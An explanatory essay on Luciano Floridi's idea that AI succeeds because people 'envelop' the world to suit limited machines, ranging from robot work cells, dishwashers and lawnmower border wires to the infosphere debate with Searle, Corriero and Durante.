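# Enveloping the World to Suit AI: Floridi's Argument and the Infosphere

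## What a robot's envelope is, and what the infosphere is

Enveloping means changing a setting so that a machine of limited abilities can work in it, instead of improving the machine to cope with the setting as it was. The philosopher Luciano Floridi took the word from industrial robotics and has used it since 2011 to explain why artificial intelligence (AI) succeeds where it does. He argues that people have spent decades rearranging homes, offices and streets around machines that understand nothing, mostly without noticing. He says the world is turning into an "infosphere" that suits those machines.

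### The robot arm and its cell

The most common industrial robot is a jointed arm bolted to the factory floor. The lengths of its segments and the limits of its joints determine which points its tip can touch. A simple arm might have two segments that move in a flat plane on freely turning joints. If the upper segment is 0.9 metres long and the forearm 0.7, the tip can touch every point between 0.2 metres from the shoulder (the arm folded back on itself) and 1.6 metres (the arm stretched out), and no others. Real arms have more joints, mechanical stops and a tool at the end, so the region they can reach is a lopsided three-dimensional volume. Engineers call this region the reach envelope or work envelope. It belongs to the arm, so if the factory moves the arm to another building, the envelope goes with it.

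A heavy arm at full speed can kill a person who steps into that volume. Factories therefore traditionally put a fence around it, with a gate that stops the arm when opened, and call the enclosure a robot cell. The fence also lets engineers control nearly everything the arm will meet. Clamps hold each part at the same spot and angle, and there are no stray objects on the bench. An arm with no camera can then weld the same seam thousands of times by repeating a stored path. If a worker sets the part down ten centimetres to the left, the arm can still easily reach it but will weld in the wrong place.

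### From reach to success

Floridi's definition of an envelope changed from the space a robot can reach to the space in which it can work successfully. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011), an editorial in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, defined an envelope as the three-dimensional space whose boundaries a robot "can reach". *Enveloping the World*, the abstract of a 2013 keynote lecture by Floridi, kept that wording and gave "reach envelope" as another name. *The Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2014), a book for general readers, instead referred to the boundaries "within which a robot can work successfully", and *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) used the same phrase.

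Floridi's argument depends on the later definition, from 2014. An arm's geometry determines what it can reach, and rearranging the room does not change that. Whether the arm succeeds at its job also depends on the room. A clamp that holds the part steady, for example, enlarges the space in which the arm can do its job. People can enlarge a machine's envelope by altering its surroundings only if the envelope is defined by where the machine can succeed. The same definition is needed for a machine with no arm, such as a program that trades bonds, to have an envelope at all. Floridi's 2011 examples, a dishwasher and a washing machine, already fit the 2014 definition better than the one he gave in 2011. In his argument, an envelope is a bounded setting, physical or digital, within which a machine of limited abilities can do its task.

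### The dishwasher and the lawnmower

One way to automate dishwashing would be to build a robot that washes dishes at a sink as a person does. Floridi pictures C-3PO, the humanoid robot from *Star Wars*, doing this. The robot would have to find a plate under the suds, grip it without dropping it, see where egg has dried on, scrub harder there, and stand the plate somewhere it will not fall.

A real dishwasher is what Floridi calls "an openable, waterproof box". A rack holds the plates upright and apart, so the machine doesn't have to find or grip them. Rotating arms spray hot water and detergent over all the dishes, clean or dirty, so it doesn't have to detect the food on them. The door keeps the water off the floor. Each feature removes the need for a skill that the humanoid would have required, leaving a pump, a heater and a timer. People still do some of the skilled work, such as scraping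 the plates, loading the rack and keeping wooden bowls out of it.

Engineers have also built humanoid robots. Floridi's 2019 example is TEO, a robot from Carlos III University of Madrid, about 1.8 metres tall and 80 kilograms in weight. It can climb stairs, open doors and iron a shirt if someone first lays the shirt on the ironing board. Its builders want it to learn household tasks by watching people do them. Floridi doubts that this is the future and expects box-like machines that take in wrinkled clothes and return them ironed.

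Floridi's other standard example is the robotic lawnmower, which he called "as stupid as your old refrigerator" in 2014. Before it can run, the owner has to lay a border wire around the area to be mown. The wire carries a weak electrical signal, and when the mower's sensors detect it, the mower turns back. Some models also follow the wire to the charging dock. The mower doesn't need to be able to tell the lawn from a flower bed, because the owner has already marked the boundary with the wire. A dishwasher comes with its envelope already built, whereas the mower's owner has to make the garden into one.

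### Three things called envelopes

Floridi uses one word for all such cases, and some later writers on AI use it even more broadly, so it now refers to three different arrangements.

A *physical envelope* consists of altered places or objects. Floridi gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where robots move the shelves and the company designs the whole building to suit the robots rather than people.

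An *informational envelope* consists of the maps, tags, formats and interfaces that people supply so that a machine can read its surroundings. Floridi's recurrent example is the RFID (radio-frequency identification) tag, a chip thinner than paper that gives an object a unique identity, as a barcode does, and that a scanner can read from a distance. If the jumpers in a stockroom are tagged, a machine can identify them without being able to recognise a jumper. Financial markets are even more fully enveloped. Floridi observes that all the data that matter there may already be machine-readable, and that programs can decide and act on them in fractions of a second.

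A *restriction of use* limits where, when or for what purpose a machine may run, and leaves the setting unchanged. Floridi thinks it plausible that a driverless shuttle could serve an airport, where conditions are highly controlled, and very unlikely that one could replace the school bus in his village, whose driver has to cope with snow, country lanes and no satellite signal. An operator who ran the shuttle only on the airport's roads, without altering them, would be restricting its use.

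Real envelopes mix these kinds. The mower's border wire, for example, is a physical object that works by supplying information. The distinction still matters to people nearby, because a restriction applies to the machine and its operator, while a physical envelope changes the place for everyone who uses it.

### Infosphere, inforg, onlife, re-ontologising

Floridi sets enveloping inside a wider philosophy of information with a vocabulary of its own, and four of its terms recur in the debate.

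The word *infosphere* dates from the 1970s and is modelled on "biosphere", the region of the planet that supports life. Floridi admits in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that he "hijacked" it. In its minimal sense, it means all informational entities, including the agents that handle information, together with their properties, processes and relations. This includes cyberspace, but also offline and analogue information, such as a paper archive or an order shouted in a pub. In its maximal sense, the word is a synonym for reality, if one interprets reality as informational. Philosophers have objected to this interpretation. For example, *Social computing and the fourth revolution* (2011), a conference paper, finds fundamental errors in how Floridi arrives at his system.

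An *inforg* is an informational organism, a being that lives by taking in, handling and passing on information. Floridi applies the term to humans and, more loosely, to some machines. The idea predates his discussion of envelopes. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, Floridi (2008) argued that after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, people are going through a fourth revolution in their view of themselves, and are slowly accepting that they may be informational organisms among many others. His 2014 book takes its title from this revolution.

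Floridi uses the word *onlife* for a life in which being online and being offline are no longer separate. He gives the example of a driver following a navigation system that updates its database in real time. It makes little sense to ask whether that driver is online or offline.

To *re-ontologise* a thing or an environment is to change what it fundamentally is, not just how people use it. (Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what kinds of thing there are.) One of Floridi's examples of enveloping is the self-lacing shoe that Nike brought out in 2016. Instead of building a robot to tie laces, Nike made a different kind of shoe, with a sensor, a battery, a motor and a system of cables that let it adjust its own fit. Floridi makes the same claim about the world when he writes that, while researchers tried and failed to build machines with real intelligence, people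 were re-ontologising the world to fit machines without it.

### How the idea developed

Floridi set out the idea in 2011, in a conference paper and in the editorial. The editorial spends only about a page on enveloping but already contains his main claims. He argues that enveloping used to happen either in stand-alone machines like the dishwasher or behind factory walls, and has since spread everywhere. If drones and driverless vehicles now move around more easily, he says, it is because of their surroundings. He also warns that people may end up adjusting to the machines.

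Floridi (2013) gave a keynote on enveloping at PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. In the abstract, he suggests that enveloping might be a single explanation for a long list of technologies, from satellite navigation to drones, and he measures its growth by the daily increase in sensors, tags, documents and connected devices. *The Fourth Revolution* then devoted a chapter to the idea, with the new definition, and added that people can become part of the mechanism, as when a website makes its visitors decipher scanned words that software cannot read.

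The warehouse, the shoe and the ironing robot come from the 2019 article, another editorial in *Philosophy & Technology*. There Floridi also distinguishes the skill a task demands, which he calls difficulty, from the computing it demands, which he calls complexity. Much of this material returns in the third chapter of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the first part of that book, Floridi argues that AI is a "divorce" between agency and intelligence, because machines now complete tasks without the intelligence that people would need for them. He connects enveloping to this thesis in the part's introduction, where he writes that turning our surroundings into an "AI-friendly infosphere" makes the divorce "not just possible, but successful".

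### Who adapts to whom

The idea has worried Floridi from the beginning. In the preface to *The Fourth Revolution*, he asks whether digital technologies will empower people or "quietly force us to adjust to them" because adjusting is the best way, or the only way, to make things work. Later in the book, he tells a parable about a marriage between a stubborn partner and a pliable one, and asks "who is going to adapt to whom".

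There are four main views of enveloping. Floridi's own is that AI succeeds because people change its surroundings, and that good design can limit the harm to people. Some writers on AI ethics see envelopes as a safeguard, arguing that a machine confined to a setting its operators understand can do less harm. A more critical view holds that rebuilding the world for machines gradually makes it less suited to human needs and does lasting damage to places and institutions that used to serve people better. The fourth view is that AI is coming to need its envelopes less, and that if robots and software agents can learn to cope with kitchens, roads and websites as they are, much of the rebuilding Floridi describes will prove temporary.

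## Floridi's argument that AI succeeds because its surroundings are changed

Floridi's 2011 and 2019 editorials contain everything needed for a step-by-step argument that AI succeeds because people change its surroundings, although neither sets it out in numbered steps.

### The premises

1. A machine can produce the same result as an intelligent person without being intelligent.
2. Machines cope well with tasks that demand a lot of computing and badly with tasks that demand a lot of skill.
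3. People can often change a task's surroundings so that the task demands less skill, even if it then demands more computing.
4. Changing the surroundings is usually cheaper or quicker than giving the machine the missing skill.
5. Therefore, machines succeed mainly where people have changed the surroundings to suit them, and will spread mainly to places where people can do the same.

The claim that results don't require intelligence goes back to the 2011 editorial. In it, Floridi distinguished AI as engineering, which tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, from AI as cognitive science, which tries to produce intelligence itself. He judged the engineering astonishingly successful and the cognitive science a "dismal disappointment". His example was IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human opponents at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and which he considered smart but not intelligent.

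In his 2019 editorial, Floridi finds the same idea in the 1955 proposal that founded the field. John McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Floridi points out that this definition concerns what people would say about a human, and leaves open what goes on inside the machine. A dishwasher may clean plates better than he does, but that doesn't mean it cleans them the way he does.

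Floridi says least about the fourth premise, on cost, but the conclusion depends on it. Without it, the argument shows only that changing the surroundings is one way for a machine to succeed, and machines might just as often succeed by acquiring the skill. He comes closest to stating the premise when he writes that whether people envelop a task is a matter of "ingenuity, economic costs, and user or customer preferences".

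The argument is strongest when it leaves aside whether any machine is intelligent. Philosophers disagree about what intelligence is, and the premises about skill, surroundings and cost don't depend on the answer. To support them, one need only show that a machine lacks some skill an unaltered setting requires, and that people usually make up for this by altering the setting.

### Difficulty and complexity

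Floridi works out which tasks suit machines by placing each task on a plane with two axes, both running from 0 to 1. The first axis is complexity, the number of steps and the amount of memory a computer needs for the task. The standard way to measure this in computer science is with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The number of steps it takes measures time, and the amount of tape it uses measures memory.

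The second axis is difficulty, or skill, which Floridi admits he has to stipulate. Researchers who study human movement separate gross motor skills, such as jumping or catching a ball, from fine motor skills, such as writing or typing, but they mostly grade how well people perform and don't rank the tasks themselves. He therefore places his four examples roughly on the plane, without numbers.

| Task | Complexity | Difficulty | Reason |
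|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a light | Low | Low | It takes very few steps, and a child can do it |
| Tying shoes | Low | High | It takes few steps but advanced finger skills |
| Washing dishes | High | Low | Every extra dish adds steps, but almost anyone can do it |
| Ironing shirts | High | High | It takes many steps and a lot of skill |

Floridi's slogan is that "difficulty is the enemy of machines, complexity is their friend". He draws an arrow from the shoe-tying corner to the dishwashing corner and predicts that successful AI will move in that direction.

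Shoes are an example of how a task can move along the arrow. Floridi quotes Kasper Rorsted, the chief executive of Adidas, who said in 2017 that the industry's biggest challenge was to build a robot that could put the lace into a shoe. At the time, people did this entirely by hand. Tying the lace is hard to automate for similar reasons. The robot would have to find two limp ends, cross them, hold a loop in place while pulling another through it, and feel when the knot was tight enough.

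Fastening Nike's self-lacing shoe is more complex than tying an ordinary lace, which involves no computing, because an algorithm has to work out how much pressure the foot needs. It is also far less difficult, because a motor winding a cable needs almost no skill.

Nike could keep the result and drop the procedure because the wearer wants a shoe that fits and doesn't mind losing the bow. This kind of translation is harder where people value the procedure itself. A parent who reads a bedtime story wants the child to hear it but usually also wants to be the one reading, so a speaker playing a recording would provide only part of what the parent wants.

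### Chess, football and "ludifying"

Floridi makes a parallel argument about the data that AI systems learn from, starting from a difference between two kinds of rules. The rules of chess are constitutive, meaning that they create the game and every legal move in it. Massimo Durante, a contributor to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an online discussion of Floridi's 2023 book, gives the example of players who lose a knight. They can declare a cork to be the missing piece, because only the rules a piece follows make it a knight.

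The rules of football are constraining. People kicked balls around before anyone wrote rules for it, and the rules only limit what players may do. For example, they forbid outfield players to handle the ball, but they don't list every way to kick it.

A program that has the rules of chess can work out every legal move and determine who has won, so it can practise without records of human play. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, used a database of grandmasters' games. AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, started with only the rules and played against itself. In nine hours it played 44 million training games and became the best chess player in the world. For comparison, Floridi cites a 2018 collection of about 6.3 million games selected from the whole history of chess. AlphaZero also learned shogi (Japanese chess) in 12 hours and Go in 13 days.

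Floridi calls data recorded from the world "historical" and data that an AI system makes entirely for itself "synthetic". He coins the verb "ludify" for turning a process into a game. If people can ludify a process and give the game constitutive rules, he expects AI to generate its own data and become the best player on the planet. He treats this as a form of enveloping. A machine that can't learn an open-ended activity gets a closed version where it can practise as much as needed.

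Floridi uses brain tumours to show the limits of ludifying. Nobody knows the exact rules by which tumours develop, and perhaps nobody ever will, so a program can't play out a tumour's growth as AlphaZero plays out a game. It can still learn from historical data, sometimes very well. In 2018, DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London trained a system on just 14,884 three-dimensional scans of the back of the eye. For a range of sight-threatening diseases, its referral recommendations were at least as good as those of experts.

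Hybrid data combine the two sources. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one neural network produces imitations, such as pictures of faces, while a second network, which has access to real examples, learns to tell the imitations from the real ones. The first network improves until its imitations resemble real pictures, although it is never given any.

Computer simulation makes the contrast between chess and football less sharp. AlphaZero needs the rules of chess to determine the position after each move and the result of the game. A simulation can determine the equivalent for an activity that has no constitutive rules. A simulated robot can kick a simulated ball millions of times, and what it learns will be useful on a real pitch to the extent that the simulation is accurate. For most real activities, the practical question is therefore how closely people can model them. Floridi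 allows for this, saying that the two kinds of rules don't set hard limits and that extracting enough constraining rules to produce reliable data would already be a great success.

### The economists' version

Economists arrived at a similar view of automation by thinking about the division of labour. One source is Herbert Simon, also a pioneer of AI, whose first major book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947), was about people. Agre and Horswill summarise its argument in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997). People can't consider every option or master every task, but organisations still thrive because they put each person in a structured environment. Division of labour makes up for people's limited range of skills, hierarchy for their limited ability to choose goals, and fixed procedures for their limited ability to invent procedures on the spot.

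In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon wrote that he thought people's greatest remaining comparative advantage over machines was flexibility. They could use their brains to solve all kinds of problems, use their senses and hands for many different tasks, and walk over rough ground to reach their work. Langlois (2002) builds on this essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He argues that automation typically requires people to redesign the work, often radically, to suit the machine, so the result may look nothing like a robotic copy of the human process. For instance, carpenters still build houses with hand-held tools, even if the tools now have electric motors, while machines make the plywood.

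Langlois goes further than Floridi in predicting that narrow machines will remain common even if engineers learn to build broad ones, because narrow machines will often be the better investment. On this view, a household with a robot that could wash dishes at the sink might still buy a dishwasher.

The closest match to Floridi's idea is what the economist David Autor calls "environmental control", which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) explains as engineering the environment to make up for the limitations of machines. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor asks how anyone could automate tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense. The title refers to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a chair or crack an egg, but they can't state the rules they follow, so a programmer can't write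 those rules down.

Environmental control avoids the problem by making the tacit skill unnecessary. Autor also discusses a second route, machine learning, in which a machine infers the rules from human examples. This matters for Floridi's argument because the second route can leave the surroundings as they are. Autor thought in 2014 that the obstacles to automating such tasks were still immense, but he did not assume, as Floridi does in his premise about cost, that environmental control would be the usual way to overcome them.

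### When an envelope is cheaper

The choice between developing more capable robots and building envelopes for simpler ones depends on scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company wants to put robots into hospitals. It can spend $10 billion once on developing robots that can cope with any hospital as it is, or it can use simpler robots that already exist and spend $1 million on altering each hospital. Altering 3,000 hospitals would cost $3 billion, much less than developing the new robots, but altering 30,000 would cost $30 billion, three times as much as developing them. The two options cost the same at 10,000 hospitals.

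Real projects usually combine machine ability with enveloping. Floridi concedes that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping, and he describes the outcome as a trade-off or equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that $2 billion buys robots of middling ability, which halve the cost of alterations to $500,000 per hospital. The combination is then cheapest for between 4,000 and 16,000 hospitals. At 10,000 hospitals, it costs $7 billion, compared with $10 billion for either ability or envelopes alone.

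The comparison changes if robots that can cope with any hospital can also cope with hotels, schools and offices, because the company can then spread the $10 billion over more sites. If ten such markets share the cost equally, developing the ability becomes the cheaper choice above 1,000 sites per market.

The choice between improving a robot and altering its surroundings also depends on who pays. The company that makes a robot usually pays for its abilities, while the site's owner often pays for the envelope, as the owner of a robotic lawnmower does by laying the border wire. A company that can leave each hospital to pay $1 million for its own alterations has little reason to spend $10 billion on a more capable robot, even where the more capable robot would cost less in total. The $1 million also excludes any inconvenience to patients and staff from the alterations.

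### What "difficult" means

The complexity axis is based on a real measure, but the difficulty axis isn't, and Floridi uses it inconsistently. He calls chess easy because a beginner can learn the rules in a few minutes, and football difficult because he considers a team of androids winning the World Cup science fiction. But a beginner can also learn the basic rules of football in a few minutes, and playing chess at world-champion level is extremely difficult.

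Dishwashing is a bigger problem because Floridi puts it at the easy end of the axis, joking that even a philosopher can do it, but also lists it among the tasks that need fine motor skills. The dishwasher is a good example of enveloping only because it removes the need for the skills a humanoid would use at the sink. If washing dishes was already easy, the dishwasher didn't turn a difficult task into a complex one.

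The premise that machines are bad at difficult tasks therefore needs a clearer definition of "difficult". If it means difficult for people, the premise has obvious exceptions, such as grandmaster-level chess. If it means difficult for machines, the premise is true by definition and so uninformative.

One solution would be to measure how much a task varies from one occasion to the next, for example in the position, shape and lighting of the objects involved. Anyone could measure this without first checking how machines perform, and it would fit Floridi's examples, since clamps, racks and border wires all work by reducing the variation a machine must handle. The premise would still have exceptions. Floridi himself says that table tennis robots make matters less clear-cut, and in table tennis almost every ball arrives differently.

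### Whether anything could refute the thesis

A more serious objection is that no evidence could count against Floridi's thesis. Every machine needs something from its surroundings. A car needs a road, a printer needs paper of the right size, and a chess program needs someone to enter the moves. If all these things are envelopes, then every success of AI depends on an envelope, and so does every success of any other technology.

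Floridi touches on this problem in his replies to critics in the Syndicate discussion. He asks how long people have been fitting the world to their technology, and whether the invention of the wheel or of writing should count. He thinks any starting point may be arbitrary, but that the process reached a turning point when the technology became digital, roughly with the work of Alan Turing. This answer dates the modern phase of enveloping but leaves open which of the many things that help a digital machine are envelopes.

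People depend on structured surroundings too, as Agre and Horswill show with everyday examples. Shoppers don't have to memorise where each supermarket keeps its butter, because every supermarket has a dairy section they can spot from a distance. Hospital staff can't see germs, so they follow fixed routines, such as treating a tongue depressor as clean if it is still in its wrapper. Agre and Horswill, who were writing about how to design simple artificial agents, argue that such arrangements reduce how much any agent has to think. Floridi therefore has to do more than find structure around a successful machine, because successful people have structure around them too.

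The thesis can be refuted only if it compares the machine with a person doing the same task. An aid could count as an envelope only if people added it to help the machine, the machine fails without it, and a person can manage without it. The lawnmower's border wire meets all three conditions. The eye scans from Moorfields don't, because doctors rely on such scans too. This stricter definition also excludes some of Floridi's own examples, such as satellite navigation, which helps human drivers at least as much as it helps machines.

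Under the stricter definition, the thesis can be tested. Machines should be adopted first where envelopes are cheap to build. If machines become common where nobody has built an envelope, or keep working after people remove it, then Floridi is wrong about those tasks. His 2019 forecasts about driverless vehicles and household robots are specific enough to check this way.

### Language models and agency without intelligence

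Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a hard case for the argument. They learn mainly from what Floridi calls historical data, in this case books, articles and web pages that people wrote for each other. Ordinary writing has no constitutive rules. Grammar constrains it, as the rules of football constrain a match, but no set of rules generates all the good answers to a question and excludes the bad ones. Floridi expected developers to move away from purely historical data wherever they could and to become more interested in ludifying, but language models made great progress by learning from enormous amounts of human text.

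Part of their training is more like a game. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, credits ChatGPT's big improvement over GPT-3 to reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. If a program can check the answers, as it can with arithmetic or with code that has to pass a test, this kind of training resembles AlphaZero's. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so developers have to rely on human judgements of quality. In either case, the model has learned from human text before the scoring begins.

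A defender of Floridi could reply that the text used to train language models was their envelope. Floridi noted in 2019 that information is increasingly digital from the moment people create it, and language models would have had far less to learn from if it had stayed on paper. But people put their writing online mostly so that other people could read it. Most of the web was therefore an envelope when developers began to train models on it only if the term covers anything that happens to suit a machine, rather than just what people make for a machine's sake. The defence works under that broader definition, but the thesis again becomes almost impossible to refute.

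Floridi's 2023 editorial defends the claim that success doesn't require intelligence, but it doesn't address this problem or mention envelopes. He argues that language models work on the form of texts, not their meaning, and so achieve by statistics what people achieve by understanding. He thinks calling them parrots is only partly right, because they combine what they have learned into new texts. He prefers to compare them to lazy students who put together a coherent essay from a dozen references without understanding much.

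As evidence, Floridi reports that ChatGPT failed in January 2023 when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He notes that such errors tend to disappear as the models improve, so this one is poor evidence about later systems. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this example. He describes language models as a new form of agency, which can act successfully and learn to do better without being intelligent. A sea wave also has effects on the world, he says, but it can't learn to have different or better ones. In the past, the only agents people encountered that could learn were animals, humans, and the gods and spirits they believed in.

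*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) reverses this description. It disputes that such models lack intelligence, and questions whether they are agents, because an agent should be something that things can be "up to". If language models do have some intelligence, Floridi's first premise is still true of dishwashers, but it no longer helps to explain some of the most capable AI systems. The stronger form of his argument would still hold, since it relies only on the gap between a machine's abilities and the demands of its setting, though that gap shrinks as the abilities grow.

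In the Syndicate replies, which he wrote in 2024 or later, Floridi still uses chess and football to explain why AI does very well in artificial domains and struggles in natural ones. He expects the pressure to turn natural environments into artificial ones to continue. Everyday language is difficult to fit into this scheme, because it is a natural domain in his sense, yet language models handle it fluently.

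The 2023 editorial also includes an example in which AI depends less on enveloping. Floridi suggests that language models could connect other AI systems, and mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT passed mathematical questions to Wolfram Alpha, a program that can interpret such questions in ordinary language. Programs normally exchange information in a fixed format that their developers agreed on in advance, which is an informational envelope. Two programs that can both handle ordinary language have less need for such a format.

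## Whether the world is becoming an infosphere

Floridi's dishwasher example involves one machine in one box, but he also makes the much larger claim that the whole world is becoming an infosphere. The claim has a modest form and a strong form, which he doesn't always distinguish.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

The modest claim, that more and more of life runs through digital records and the machines that handle them, is easy to support. In a 2007 lecture, *The Future Development of the Information Society*, Floridi cited an estimate that the world produced about five exabytes (five billion gigabytes) of new information in 2002. That is as much as 37,000 book collections the size of the Library of Congress's, and 92% of it was stored on magnetic media, mostly hard disks.

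The strong claim, which underlies the maximal sense of "infosphere", is that reality is best described as information. On that interpretation, Floridi writes in *The Fourth Revolution*, "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". In a 2008 defence of what he calls informational structural realism, he committed himself to viewing the world as the totality of informational objects interacting with each other.

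Only the modest claim describes a change in the world. If reality consists of information, it did so before anyone built a computer, and adding tags and sensors cannot make it more informational. So the claim that the world is *becoming* an infosphere must be about how people live or think. Floridi often means how they think. In the 2007 lecture, he predicted that people would increasingly understand the world in informational terms, until "infosphere" became another word for everything that exists.

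In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, the philosopher Rafael Capurro says he thinks the digital is now the prevalent perspective from which people understand things, but that this view doesn't commit him to any claim about the ultimate nature of reality. He agrees with Floridi in rejecting the theory that reality is ultimately digital, but argues that Floridi has replaced it with an "informational Platonism" that is just as metaphysical.

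### Ontological friction

Floridi believes that the online and offline worlds are merging because of a decline in *ontological friction*, which he later renamed informational friction. The term covers all the forces that oppose the flow of information in an environment, and therefore the work needed to obtain, process and pass on information. Distance, noise, lack of time or memory, and large amounts of data all increase it. Floridi imagines a scale from 0 to 1. A firewall that lets nothing through has a friction of 1, and a society becomes more "porous" as its friction approaches 0. He gives no method for measuring the values in between.

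He used the idea to explain privacy in *The ontological interpretation of informational privacy* (2005). His 2014 book illustrates it with four students who share a house. If the walls are thick and each student has their own bathroom, they learn little about each other without making an effort. Thin walls would reduce their privacy, and glass walls would almost eliminate it. Anyone who draws the curtains deliberately increases the friction.

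Floridi's argument that falling friction merges the two worlds starts inside the computer, where programs and data are both strings of digits. A machine can therefore act on a digital record without anyone translating it first. He compares this to channelling water through pipes made of ice. Tags and sensors then bring physical objects into the same system, so a machine can register a car's location without a person typing it in. Finally, devices start to connect on their own. A phone joins the home network when its owner walks through the door, without the owner logging in or even noticing. People used to think of the space of information as somewhere they logged in to and out of. Once nobody has to log in, Floridi argues, the line between online and offline disappears.

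This last step is weak, because being able to move easily between online and offline doesn't make them the same. The driver in Floridi's example of onlife may not be able to say whether she is online, but if her navigation system loses the signal, she will find out. The distinction still helps predict what will stop working, even though it is no longer much use for describing what she is doing.

Floridi says that radio and television could only reduce friction, whereas digital technologies can also increase it, as encryption does. He adds that how open an environment is depends on the abilities of whoever is in it. A scanner can identify a product from its barcode, for example, but a shopper can't. An informational envelope lowers friction for machines, but it may not help people and may even make things harder for them. If a restaurant replaces its printed menu with a code that only a phone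 can read, a customer without a phone has to ask what there is to eat.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle attacked the strong claim in a 2014 review of *The Fourth Revolution* in The New York Review of Books, and he and Floridi then argued about it on the letters page. Searle distinguishes two kinds of information. People have information in their conscious minds whatever anyone else thinks. Books, computers and thermometers contain information only because conscious beings treat them as containing it. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the heat even if nobody is there, but on Searle's view its height means 38 degrees only because people take it to. Both kinds of information depend on consciousness, which depends on brains, which depend on physics and chemistry, so he concludes that information can't be what reality basically consists of.

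Searle also objects to the idea of a fourth revolution. He argues that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud described things that exist independently of observers (the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious), while the information in Floridi's revolution depends on observers. McGinn (2014), in a letter supporting Searle, blamed much contemporary talk about information and computation on confusing the two senses of "information".

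Floridi replied that he had never claimed to know whether the world in itself is informational, but that he does know people now conceptualise it that way, for example when they describe DNA as a code or the mind as the brain's software. He also rejected Searle's division of things into those that depend on an observer and those that don't, because many things are relational. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, although sand is never food. Similarly, a train timetable is informative only if it contains the right kind of message and has the right kind of receiver.

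Searle answered that the new claim was "either false or trivial". In his view, it is false if it means that the world is informational, and trivial if it means that people's concepts of the world are informational, because all concepts that fit the facts give people information.

Searle has good reason to complain that Floridi changed his position. Floridi's denial is hard to reconcile with the 2008 paper, unless he was committing there only to a way of describing the world. But Searle is too quick to call the revised claim trivial. People now explain heredity with codes and minds with software, but they have not always done so. This is a claim about the history of ideas that a historian could check.

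The comparison with food points to a deeper disagreement with Searle, who thinks that information requires a conscious mind. Food requires only an organism, and bacteria feed without being conscious. If information is like food in this respect, a scanner might count as a receiver. Floridi doesn't take the comparison that far, and he would have trouble doing so for the timetable, because he insists that machines don't understand anything.

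Enveloping works whichever view is right. A border wire turns a robotic mower back whether or not philosophers call its signal information.

*The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere* (Corriero, 2021) reports a similar complaint about the word "infosphere" from the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris. Ferraris thinks the word confuses the everyday sense of information with the computing sense. Much of what the web stores is a record of what people did and doesn't inform anyone. He proposes calling this mass of records the "docusphere", and says that it rests on the biosphere, meaning human life and its needs, without which the whole system would have no purpose.

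### An open world or a surrounding

Corriero's own article, in the philosophy journal *Trópos*, is about how living in an infosphere might affect people. He starts from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's distinction between an *Umwelt*, the surroundings an animal has to respond to in order to live, and a *Welt*, an open world in which a being can act freely. Philosophers such as Max Scheler and Helmuth Plessner argued that humans have no fixed surroundings of their own and can delay a response, see the limits of their setting and rebuild it.

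Corriero fears that people could use this ability to build a setting so comfortable and all-enclosing that they no longer see its limits. They would then only react to it, as "predictable and largely functional agents". He finds support in Arnold Gehlen, another German philosopher, who described humans as creatures that need discipline and are easy to train, which might make them too well suited to such a setting.

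Corriero admits that the distinction is open to criticism, and that von Uexküll knew animals also shape their environments. He also argues entirely from philosophy, without observations of people using digital systems, so he shows at most that the danger is conceivable.

An ordinary web form shows what the danger might look like. Suppose a woman applies for a parking permit, and the form asks whether she owns or rents her home. She does neither, because she lives in her mother's house and looks after her. On paper, she could have explained this in the margin for a clerk to consider. On the web form, she must pick one of the two answers to continue, so she can only react to it, while the form's designer can still add a third answer. In this example, the applicant's small share of people's ability to rebuild their setting has passed to the designer, so people as a whole have not lost that ability.

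Corriero's remedy comes from Floridi, who calls it "infraethics". It means building an environment that favours good conduct but leaves the final choice to each person. One example would be a default setting that protects privacy but that the user can change. Such a setting would not help the applicant, who needs a way to tell the designer that an answer is missing.

### Politics with constitutive rules

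Massimo Durante's essay in the Syndicate discussion extends the argument to government. Durante points out that conduct is easier to predict under constitutive rules, such as those of chess. A computer can simulate how agents will interact, forecast the outcomes, and use the results to train AI systems that predict conduct even better. AI therefore encourages people to rebuild social space around constitutive rules.

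Durante describes three conceptions of political space, which he thinks now coexist. In the modern one, a state rules a territory with borders. In the contemporary one, the digital and physical worlds overlap, and power lies in controlling the protocols and interfaces between them. In the third, which is now approaching, political space is itself something to calculate and predict. He asks whether this would fulfil "the modern political dream of a computable space", and what political game will then be played.

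Speed limits illustrate the difference. A driver can break an ordinary limit and then tell a court that she was taking an injured child to hospital. If the car's software prevents her from exceeding the limit, she can't commit the offence, and no court gets to consider her excuse. But driving still isn't defined by its rules the way chess is, because the road also contains ice, cyclists and older cars without the software. Durante's idea fits best where an institution creates the activity. A bank transfer or a visa application exists only as a move in a system of rules, so whoever writes the software can determine every possible move.

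In his reply, Floridi concedes that citizens may live under constitutive rules that they don't perceive, and so don't understand, "let alone have meaningfully consented to". He also fears that such systems will blur the separation of powers, since software can create a rule and enforce it at the same time. The people who control the software may be unelected, and accountable to the markets they serve rather than the societies they regulate.

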